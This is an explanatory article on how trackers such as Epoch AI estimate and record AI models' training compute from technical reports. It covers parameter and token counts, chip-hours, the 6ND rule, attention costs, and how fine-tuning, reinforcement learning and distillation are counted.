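# How training compute databases are compiled from AI technical reports

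## What a training compute database contains

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to follow the growth of AI development, and some regulatory frameworks set thresholds based on it. Few developers publish the number, so trackers (organisations or individuals who collect data on many models) estimate it from other details in developers' technical reports, such as the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the chips used for training. A training compute database is a tracker's table of these estimates. The best-known one belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. In late November 2026 it covered 3,731 models, with training compute figures for 1,429.

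### The record for Llama 2-70B

Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's columns, takes most of its examples from Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released on July 18, 2023. Meta documented the model unusually well, so its row is much fuller than average.

In the entry for one Meta model, the "Parameters" column lists 70 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, which in a neural network are the weights and biases. The database gives the amount of training data in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. Meta trained this model on 2 trillion tokens and went through them once.

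Several columns describe the hardware. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on Nvidia A100 chips, and Epoch AI lists 1,000 chips and a training time of 1,728 hours. Training time means elapsed time, so ten chips running for one hour count as one hour. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time gives chip-hours, or GPU-hours when the chips are graphics processors (GPUs). The result for this model is about 1.73 million GPU-hours, within half a percent of the 1,720,320 Meta reported.

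The training compute entry is about 8.1 × 10²³ operations. The database also records an estimation method ("Hardware, Operation counting"), a confidence level ("Confident", which means accurate within a factor of about three) and a free-text note with the working. The note for this model contains two calculations, one from chip-hours that gives 7.7 × 10²³ and one from parameters and tokens that gives 8.4 × 10²³. The entry lies between them. Such notes allow an outsider to check a figure or redo it with a different assumption.

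Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak speed, as stated by their maker, that goes into operations the training mathematically requires. For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI gives this entry to ten decimal places, at about 0.4192. The value equals the compute figure, 8.1 × 10²³, divided by the number of operations Meta's GPU-hours would have yielded at peak speed, so somebody evidently calculated it from the compute figure rather than measuring it. The power draw, 796 kilowatts, is also a calculation. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their rated power and adds allowances for servers and cooling, so a wrong chip count would make the power figure wrong.

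The downloadable files have more columns than the guide explains. A mirror of the files on the data-sharing site DataHub has columns including lower and upper bounds on training compute, chip-hours and the number format used in training.

### Units and conventions

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Floating-point is a format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. Older papers often write "FLOPS" for either, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

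Training compute varies so much between models that trackers compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Llama 2-70B took over a million times as much, a difference of six orders of magnitude. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three orders of magnitude more than Llama 2-70B. An error of a factor of two is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it hardly shows on a chart that runs from AlexNet to Grok 4, but it can easily put two models from the same year in the wrong order.

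Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, called a multiply-add. Some papers count this step as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation, counts it as two FLOP to match the way chip makers usually state speeds. Anyone who copies a count of multiply-adds without doubling it will record half the true figure.

The other convention is that Epoch AI counts every operation as one FLOP, regardless of the precision of the numbers. For some older models the relevant operations used whole numbers, and Epoch AI counts those as if they were floating-point. Developers can train with 32-bit numbers (FP32) or with shorter, less precise 16-bit ones (FP16 or BF16), which modern chips process faster. A developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit training can therefore perform more FLOP in the same number of chip-hours, which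 raises the recorded compute.

### The five estimation methods

Epoch AI also records how it arrived at each figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page built on the database, defines the five labels:

- **Reported**: the developer states the training compute.
- **Operation counting**: the parameters, training data or architecture are public, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate how many operations the training needed.
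- **Hardware**: the training time or the type of chip is public, and Epoch AI estimates the total from the rate of computation.
- **Cost**: the price of the training is public, and Epoch AI works out how much hardware use that budget would have bought.
- **Benchmarks**: Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

A record can have more than one label, as the Llama 2-70B record does. When a report supports both operation counting and a hardware-based estimate, Epoch AI prefers operation counting because the hardware-based estimate usually requires guessing utilization. Users can also filter records by label. For example, anyone studying how test scores rise with compute needs to exclude figures labelled "Benchmarks", since those are based on an assumed relationship between scores and compute.

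### From 15 systems to 3,731

Tracking compute in this way largely dates back to *AI and compute*, a May 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing by a factor of more than 300,000. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations. Training Llama 2-70B took about 9,400 petaflop/s-days.

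The post already used both main methods. Where a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed and the training time, assuming the chips had achieved a third of that speed. They used both methods when they could, and in most cases they also checked with the papers' authors. Epoch AI follows the same conventions on multiply-adds and number formats today, though Amodei and Hernandez conceded that ignoring precision made "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

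OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. For five systems the post gives both calculations, and the larger result is never more than about one and a half times the smaller. This agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI did not always use its standard utilization of 33%. It assumed 50% for the speech-recognition system DeepSpeech2; with 33%, the two results would have differed by almost a factor of two. OpenAI later added older systems, back to the perceptron of 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Many of the older papers left out the computational setup, so for these it aimed only to get the order of magnitude right.

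Fifteen systems is a small sample, and adding a few more could change the estimated trend. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) responded with a dataset of 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 on, with a separate trend for the largest models that began in late 2015 at a far higher level of compute and doubled about every ten months. They thought the two earlier results conflicted because both used few data points and assumed a single trend. They acknowledged that their own split has a weakness, since they first chose the "large-scale" systems by intuition and found a statistical criterion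 afterwards.

Their dataset included, with permission, part of the work of three other trackers, the Akronomicon (a leaderboard of large models), AI Tracker and Computer Progress. It later grew into Epoch AI's database, which was a Google spreadsheet until January 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. Outsiders could submit entries. Reviewers checked whether values looked reasonable but did not redo every calculation. For instance, they checked whether a model seemed to have used far more or less compute than others from the same year, which catches errors of a factor of ten but not errors of a factor of two.

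According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI adopted the current numerical definitions of its confidence levels in June 2024, replacing verbal ones. In July 2025 it expanded the documentation from "notable" models, which meet criteria such as high citation counts or wide use, to every model on its list. An automated web search now looks for new releases each week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI states that major models should appear within two weeks of release.

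### How much of the table is filled

Most rows have far fewer fields filled in than the one for Llama 2-70B. In late November 2026, the columns that matter most for estimating compute had the following coverage.

| Column | Models with an entry | Share of 3,731 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Training hardware (type of chip) | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
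| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| MFU | 63 | 2% |

At least 948 models have a parameter count but no compute figure. Operation counting requires the amount of training data as well as the parameter count. Hardware-based estimates require more inputs, and the table shows that few models have all of them. Epoch AI has a training time for fewer than one model in six and an MFU for one in sixty, so nearly every hardware-based estimate has to take utilization from another source, usually comparable models. Even a value in the MFU column may be an estimate, as the Llama 2-70B record shows.

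The label in the confidence column describes the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are missing. The column is filled in for 3,535 models, more than 2,100 of which have no compute figure. A row marked "Confident" may therefore have only a reliable parameter count, so the number of such rows does not show how many compute figures are reliable.

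Information is often scarcest for the models whose compute would be most interesting to know. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive recent models.

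### Who reuses the data, and who makes separate estimates

Epoch AI lets anyone reuse the database for free with credit, and many publications do. Our World in Data downloaded the copy it uses for its charts on November 26, 2026. The AI Index uses a copy from February 12, 2026 for its charts of parameters, training data, training time and compute, and its section on the energy use and carbon emissions of training also draws on Epoch AI's data. The Economist has also used the database.

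The matching compute figures for Grok 4 in all of these places are copies of one estimate. If Epoch AI assumed too many chips, every copy is too high by the same amount, and the error carries over into anything another author calculates from it. Small differences between the figures are no more informative, because they may only reflect when each copy was made. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly model counts may differ from those in its previous edition because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. Stanford HAI's report also says that training compute "can be estimated independently". That is true in that the developer doesn't have to announce the total, but the estimates in the report still come from Epoch AI.

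Labels can also become less precise when the data is reused. Our World in Data divides the models into those whose compute the developer reported and those whose compute Epoch AI estimated. It puts every record without the "Reported" label in the estimated group, including the few for which Epoch AI has recorded no method. The estimated group therefore includes both Llama 2-70B, for which Meta published the GPU-hours, parameters and tokens used in the calculation, and models for which Epoch AI had little more than test scores.

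The Models Table, which the consultant Alan D. Thompson compiles by hand, covers more than 800 language models and includes his own estimates. Unlike Epoch AI's database, the public version has no column for training compute in FLOP. It lists parameters, training tokens and a score that Thompson describes as quick and dirty, which is the square root of parameters times tokens (both in billions), divided by 300. Llama 2-70B would score about 1.2. Compute is awkward to derive from the table because the parameter column gives each model's total, while sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token and their compute depends on that smaller number. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so an estimate based on the total would be about 33 times too high. Thompson's paid version lists both numbers.

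Thompson (2026) also uses looser methods. He prints his estimates in italics and infers them from developers' prices, test scores, chip supply, comparison with open models, and news and rumours. He also has private contacts at several laboratories, and readers cannot check what he learns from them. He says an entry of 2 trillion parameters means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion. As evidence that the approach works, he points to his estimates of 3 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, which matched the number Elon Musk gave in November 2025. These are closer to one successful estimate than two, because Musk described both models as based on the same 3-trillion-parameter model, and Thompson had inferred from xAI's statements that Grok 4 was an upgrade of an existing model.

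Agreement between Thompson and Epoch AI is stronger evidence than agreement between Epoch AI and Our World in Data, although Thompson and Epoch AI do use each other's work. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman credit Thompson's table as one of the sources in which Epoch AI found models to add. That in itself does little to weaken the evidence, since Epoch AI still has to estimate the compute of a model it finds there. Thompson also supports his figure of 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1 by noting that Ege Erdil of Epoch AI reached the same figure, which Erdil had warned could easily be off by a factor of two.

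## Which figures to take from a report, and which computation to count

When a developer has not stated a model's training compute, an estimator looks in the technical report for the number of parameters, the number of tokens the model processed and the chip-hours. Reports often contain several plausible figures for each. The estimator also has to decide which of the developer's computation to count toward the model, since a finished model usually comes after many experiments and may build on an earlier model or learn from text that another model generated.

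### Finding or rebuilding the parameter count

Developers often report the parameter count. If they describe only the architecture, an estimator can calculate the count by adding up the parameters in each layer. A fully connected layer, which connects each of N inputs to each of M outputs, has about N × M parameters. If the developer has published code, it can be simpler to load the model and count its parameters with software.

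Epoch AI demonstrates the method on the Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose architecture most current language models build on. It represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers. It has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers. Each pair contains three attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, and two feed-forward blocks.

| Part of the Transformer | Calculation | Parameters |
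|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block | 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 8.4 million |
| One attention block | 16 × (64 × 192 + 64 × 1,024) | 1.2 million |
| All six pairs | 6 × (3 × 1.2 million + 2 × 8.4 million) | 123 million |
| Final layer, which scores 30,000 possible tokens | 1,024 × 30,000 | 31 million |
| Two embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers | 2 × 1,024 × 30,000 | 61 million |

Epoch AI's parameter count comes to about 215 million, close to the 213 million Google reported, but the match is partly luck because two errors nearly cancel. The count assumes each attention block receives 64 numbers as input, when it actually receives 1,024. With the correct input size, each block would have 4.2 million parameters, and the total would rise by 53 million. The count also includes three separate tables for the embeddings and final layer, although Google used one shared table, which makes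 the total 61 million too high. The same attention calculation would give too low a count for a model without a published total, and there would be no reported figure to reveal the error.

Even when a report states a parameter count, that count may include or exclude the embedding tables. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models, in eight sizes, that the research group EleutherAI and its partners trained for scientific study. Each model's name gives its total parameter count. The smallest, "70M", has 18.9 million parameters outside the embedding tables and was called "19M" until January 2023. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the two counts are within about 6% of each other, so the choice between them matters mainly for small models.

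### Tokens processed and tokens in the dataset

Training compute depends on how many tokens the model processed, which can be more or fewer than the dataset contains. Every model in the Pythia suite processed 299.9 billion tokens. Half of them trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text of 334 billion tokens, so they stopped before completing one pass. The other half trained on a version without near-duplicates, which has 207 billion tokens, and went through it about one and a half times. Using the dataset size as the token count would give an estimate 11% too high for the first group and 31% too low for the second.

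Estimators usually calculate the number of training tokens by multiplying the dataset size by the number of epochs (passes through the data). If the report gives the batch size and the number of training steps, multiplying those is better because the result doesn't depend on how anyone counted the dataset. For Pythia, 2,097,152 tokens per step times 143,000 steps gives the reported total exactly. Some developers train in stages, so the estimator has to add up the tokens from each stage. Apple trained its AFM-server model on 6.3 trillion tokens, then another trillion, then 100 billion more.

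Users of the database face the same problem in its dataset-size column. Epoch AI's early guide asked contributors to enter distinct data, without multiplying by epochs, and to count text in words, at roughly three words for every four tokens. Some entries still followed this guidance in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from the database with entries up to March 2025. The table lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, but 2.6 trillion words for Falcon-180B, converted from 3.5 trillion tokens. For GPT-4 it lists 4.9 trillion words. Epoch AI started from an unconfirmed report of 13 trillion tokens, converted it to words, and halved the result because the data was counted as two passes. Anyone who estimated compute by multiplying that column by the parameter count would get a result a quarter too low for Falcon-180B and more than 60% too low for GPT-4, relative to the reported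 number of tokens processed.

### Chip-hours for one model or for a family

Some reports state chip-hours directly, and others give the number of chips and the elapsed time. Before converting the hours to FLOP, the estimator should check which models they cover.

Meta reported 3.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining the whole Llama 2 family. Epoch AI's note on the 70B model correctly uses only the 1,720,320 hours that went to that model. Using the family total would have made the estimate 1.9 times too high. This mistake is easy to make because the family total is more prominent, and the error is too small for a reviewer to catch with a plausibility check.

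Biderman and colleagues report the Nvidia A100 chip-hours used for each model size. The 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300, the smallest took 510, and training one model of each size took 136,070 in total. They calculated these figures from the time per training step, the number of steps and the number of chips. The figures therefore exclude time the chips spent idle or recovering from crashes, and the cluster's own records would show more hours.

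When a report doesn't break down compute by model, whoever compiles the database has to guess each model's share. For Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of video models for robotics, Epoch AI started from 10,000 H100 chips running for three months and estimated a total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then assigned a fifth of this to one 14-billion-parameter model, without giving a reason in its note. If the true share was half, the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5.

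### Making and keeping the record

According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add new entries almost daily, starting with whatever information is easy to find. They may work out the compute later, so an empty compute cell for a recent model can mean that nobody has calculated it yet. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a family of models normally enters the database through the version that used the most compute. This is another reason to check which models a report's chip-hours cover, because the estimator usually needs the largest model's share.

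Epoch AI's early guide told contributors to record in the notes where each input came from, down to the page and figure, and to link to a computational notebook if a calculation had more than about five terms. It also provided the labels "Unverified", for entries the database manager had not yet reviewed, and "Wrong", for entries with a known mistake that nobody had been able to correct. In November 2026, about 1,690 models had notes, and at least 261 of them had no compute figure. Notes can also explain digits that look meaningful but aren't. Inflection AI stated that Inflection-2 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, but the 2025 table lists 1.001 × 10²⁵, and the note's writer attributed the extra digit to the database software.

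Epoch AI relies on a language model to identify the number format used in training, which determines which peak speed applies. Reports often mention the format only in passing or leave it to the published code. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes the process. A program collects a model's technical report and code, searches them for terms such as "fp16", and extracts the 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then reads the extracts from each source and lists its findings with evidence. Finally, it compares the findings and assigns a format, or records that it found none. It gives technical reports priority over code because the developer may have changed the code since training.

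Epoch AI compared the output with labels staff had assigned by hand. The documentation gives an error rate of 4% on 192 models, and the 2025 article gives 8 errors in 194. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Most errors occurred where GPT-4.1 had to infer the format from the hardware or a software library's default settings, and some were confident conclusions based on weak evidence.

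An error rate of this size matters less than the number of models with no label. The program found a number format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest include many prominent recent ones whose developers publish little about training. For these models the estimator has to guess the format, for instance by assuming that developers used 32-bit numbers before 2019. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

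### The final run and all the other runs

Trackers leave out the compute a developer uses for small-scale experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, define the compute of a final run as the compute used to pre-train and post-train the model it produces. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training is the later phases, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

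Pythia's published training times show how much this boundary can exclude. Training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours, while all the training for the paper took 544,280. The total is four times as large because Biderman and colleagues trained every size on both versions of the Pile, then retrained everything after making the batch sizes and learning schedules uniform. An estimate for the finished 12-billion-parameter model would cover 72,300 hours, or 13% of the total.

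Even 544,280 is probably too low. It is exactly four times 136,070, which would be right only if both rounds took equally long. The second round ran much faster per chip because it used a more efficient method of calculating attention, so the first must have needed more hours than this total allows. The figure also leaves out the models that the team partly retrained for an experiment on gender bias.

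Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find 22.6% and 12.3%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

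The main argument for a narrow boundary is comparability. Reports sometimes describe the final run but almost never the experiments. Denain and Wu could do their calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A table that mixed a few hundred narrow figures with three wide ones would be useless for comparing models. The narrow figure also suits studies of how performance rises with compute, since a crashed run that left nothing behind did not improve the model.

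Estimating the chips, electricity or money that AI development consumes requires the wide boundary. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion, so counting only released models would miss nine tenths of the spending. They also point out that a competitor who learns from a leading company what works can skip many of the experiments. The cost of copying a model is therefore closer to the narrow figure than to the wide one, which better reflects the cost of inventing it.

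The narrow boundary is the only practical choice for a database of thousands of models, but it makes summing the compute column a poor way to estimate how much compute a company or the industry used.

### Base models and fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune somebody else's finished model, meaning they train it further. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the new model's total, but its documentation is less clear about whether the total also includes the fine-tuning compute. According to the page on estimation, the total includes pretraining and base models, and fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. A reader could take this to mean that the total excludes fine-tuning, but the guide to the columns defines the total as "pretrain + finetune".

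Individual records suggest that the current rule is to enter a total that includes fine-tuning and to show the fine-tuning compute again in a separate column, so adding the two columns counts it twice. AI Singapore made SEA-LION v3 by training Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on another 200 billion tokens. In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI adds 8 × 10²² FLOP for this training to the 7.93 × 10²⁴ it estimates for Meta's model, and enters 8.01 × 10²⁴. For NVLM-X, an Nvidia model that handles images and text, it adds 2 × 10²² FLOP to the total for the underlying Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B, and also enters the 2 × 10²² in the fine-tuning column.

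Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuning compute when it considers the amount negligible. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct for 96 hours on a single chip, using about 10²⁰ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the model with Llama's total. This omission is harmless, but leaving out the base model's compute is more worrying. That seems to have happened with SPHINX, a vision model from Shanghai AI Lab and partners. It builds on Llama 2-13B, which would have taken about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain on Meta's 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists SPHINX at 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of that. Either somebody overlooked the rule to include the base model's compute, or the figure predates that rule.

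Inherited compute makes sense as a measure of everything that shaped a model's parameters, but it causes trouble when people use the column for anything else:

- Four rows, for Qwen2-72B and Nvidia's three NVLM models, each have about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly all of it comes from a single pretraining run by Alibaba. Denain and Wu avoid this kind of double counting when they total a company's final runs.
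- A ranking by country could credit Singapore with a model of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although only 1% of the work was AI Singapore's.
- Epoch AI's training-time column leaves out the base model while the compute column includes it, so the two don't describe the same work. Dividing the Nemotron total by Nvidia's 96 chip-hours would imply a chip running at 23,000 times its peak speed.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

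In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning and some fine-tuning on examples to the base version of its earlier model, V3. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate for R1's extra training, equal to 18% of V3's compute.

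The 2025 table listed R1 at 5.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 4.56 × 10²⁴ for its base model, V3, and 6.1 × 10²³ for the additional training. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate for V3, which also lowered R1's total. The reduction was nearly twice the compute used for R1's additional training, so for a model like this, the error in the base model's estimate can be larger than all of the post-training compute.

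Other reasoning models get no such addition. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. It calculated that figure from an assumed 18 trillion tokens of pre-training alone. The gap between QwQ-32B and R1 in the table therefore partly reflects how much Epoch AI knew about each model.

A deeper problem with the definition is that it allows two methods that can give different totals for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI states that contributors can calculate training compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps in which a model's parameters change. For pre-training on existing text, both methods cover the same work. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates attempts at tasks, which uses compute without changing any parameters. GPU-hours include this compute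 if the developer reports the hours for it, but a count of gradient updates leaves it out.

The results can differ greatly, as they do for AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its larger version played 29 million games. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which normally required its neural network to evaluate a position. At about 200 moves per game, this comes to 9.3 trillion evaluations. DeepMind then updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions, and updating on one position takes about as much computation as three evaluations. Playing the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much computation as learning from them.

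Based on the size of AlphaGo Zero's network, one evaluation takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Self-play then comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the network updates to 6.5 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI once described AlphaGo Zero as one of the first two models to exceed 10²³ FLOP, but now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI's changelog has no entry for the change, but the new figure matches the estimate for the updates so closely that Epoch AI has almost certainly stopped counting self-play. By the new figure, GPT-3 needed almost 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that it needed 1.5 times as much.

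It is defensible either to leave out the computation used for self-play or to count it. Self-play produced AlphaGo Zero's training data, and nobody counts the effort that people put into writing the text for a language model. But DeepMind could not have trained the program without those games, and it had to run the chips that played them. Comparison is difficult because what gets counted may depend on which estimation method a report allows. If Epoch AI estimated one reinforcement-learning system from GPU-hours and another from updates, their figures could differ by a factor of hundreds even if both systems used the same resources.

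The copy of the database that DataHub posted in March 2026 has a newer field for post-training compute next to the older one for fine-tuning compute. DataHub describes the new field as covering learning from human feedback, "fine-tuning, etc.", so by that description the two overlap. Epoch AI's own guide still listed only the fine-tuning column in November 2026. Epoch AI has not published a rule for separating the two, so users can't tell whether to add them. One sensible division would be to use "fine-tuning" for work on a model that somebody had already released and "post-training" for the later phases of a developer's own model. The fine-tuning column is also sparse, with values for 260 models, while 709 models have a named base model.

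### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it. Generating the data therefore takes more compute than training on it if the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student and the student trains on each token once.

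Denain and Wu treat synthetic data generation as research and development, not part of the final training run. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on more than 25 million synthetic examples, and Epoch AI's calculation for the model also leaves out the compute used to generate them. The frontier-model file in DataHub's copy, however, has a separate column for distillation and synthetic-data compute. This is a good solution because readers interested in total resource use can add that compute and others can ignore it. Filling in the column still requires the developer to disclose how much text it generated and with which model.

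It is harder to decide whether a student model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI lists Maverick at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵, so including the teacher would make Maverick's figure almost 25 times as large. Every student would have a higher total than its teacher, and the table would count the compute of a teacher with ten students eleven times. But leaving the teacher out understates the compute that a developer without a model like Behemoth would have needed to produce Maverick.

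The teacher model sometimes belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. MiniMax's recorded compute includes none of the compute used to train Claude, although the exchanges may have let MiniMax skip some experiments.

The transfer can also be unintentional. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. DeepSeek conceded that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Those answers took compute to produce, but a developer that collects them along with the rest of the web has no record of how much.

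## Counting operations: six times parameters times tokens

An estimator can calculate a dense language model's training compute (C) from its parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it processed (D), using the rule C = 6ND. The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and researchers still use it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and its 36 trillion tokens to get 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

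### Where the six comes from

Most parameters in a transformer are weights in fully connected layers. When a token passes through such a layer, the computer does one multiply-add for each weight. Each multiply-add counts as 2 FLOP, so for a model with N parameters, the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the weights to improve the prediction. It goes from the last layer to the first and does two calculations at each one. The first finds how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient of the weights). The second finds the same thing for the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs that result. Each calculation takes about one multiply-add, or 2 FLOP, per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives a total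 of 6N.

Training also requires updating the weights, which takes several operations per parameter but happens only once per batch. Meta's batches for Llama 3.1-405B contained 16 million tokens, so the updates added negligible compute per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at three times the forward pass, instead of twice, when batches are very small. The ratio of backward to forward compute falls to one when batches are large and most of the work is in the first layer, because that layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to.

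Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula by adding up a transformer's layers. In their standard design, each layer has 12 × width² weights, where width is the length of the list of numbers representing a token. For other kinds of network, Epoch AI uses a more general version that counts connections, each of which links one input to one output. It doubles the number of connections to get the operations in the forward pass, triples the result to include the backward pass, and multiplies by the number of training examples and the number of epochs. If the network uses each weight once per token, there are as many connections as weights, and the calculation reduces to 6ND.

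### Llama 3.1-405B and the meaning of "reported"

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama 3.1-405B's size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula then gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta states 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the same number. Meta probably used the formula too, so the match is probably not an independent test of it. Meta describes 3.8 × 10²⁵ as a "training budget" and chose the model's size to suit it, so the number was at least partly a plan. A count that included all the work in the attention blocks would also have been higher, between 3.9 and 4.1 × 10²⁵. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta's scaling experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the same budget, and the formula gives 3.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP for those values.

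Figures for older models also depend on who calculated them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher at 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, which is exactly 6 × 280 billion parameters × 325 billion tokens. DeepMind first published 5.76 × 10²³, then raised it to 6.3 × 10²³ after a more detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced its Chinchilla model. Epoch AI lists Gopher at 6.3 × 10²³ and Chinchilla, which had a similar compute budget, at 5.8 × 10²³, which matches DeepMind's first figure for Gopher. The 9% difference between Epoch AI's figures for the two models may therefore only reflect a change in counting method.

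Epoch AI enters the developer's own figure if there is one and otherwise makes an estimate. The developer knows the exact parameter and token counts, but its figure can still miss whatever the formula leaves out. Tools called profilers count a network's operations directly, but Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate and sometimes skip operations. Chip-hours provide a more independent check.

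### Attention

N includes the weights in the attention blocks, but those blocks also do work that involves no weights. They compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model processes together, and then combine information from those tokens according to the resulting scores. Each of these two steps takes one multiply-add per unit of width for every token in the context. With the backward pass, the total per token is:

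12 × layers × width × context length

A language model learns to predict the next token, so developers apply a mask that lets each token draw only on those before it. The mask covers about half of all token pairs, and *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) notes that the computer doesn't always need to calculate them. If the software skips them, the 12 becomes a 6.

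Llama 3.1-405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta did most of the training with a context of 8,192 tokens and extended the context to 131,072 in a later stage.

| Context length | 6N, FLOP per token | Attention, all pairs | Attention, masked pairs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.43 × 10¹² | 0.20 × 10¹² (8% of 6N) | 0.10 × 10¹² (4%) |
| 131,072 | 2.43 × 10¹² | 3.25 × 10¹² (134%) | 1.62 × 10¹² (67%) |

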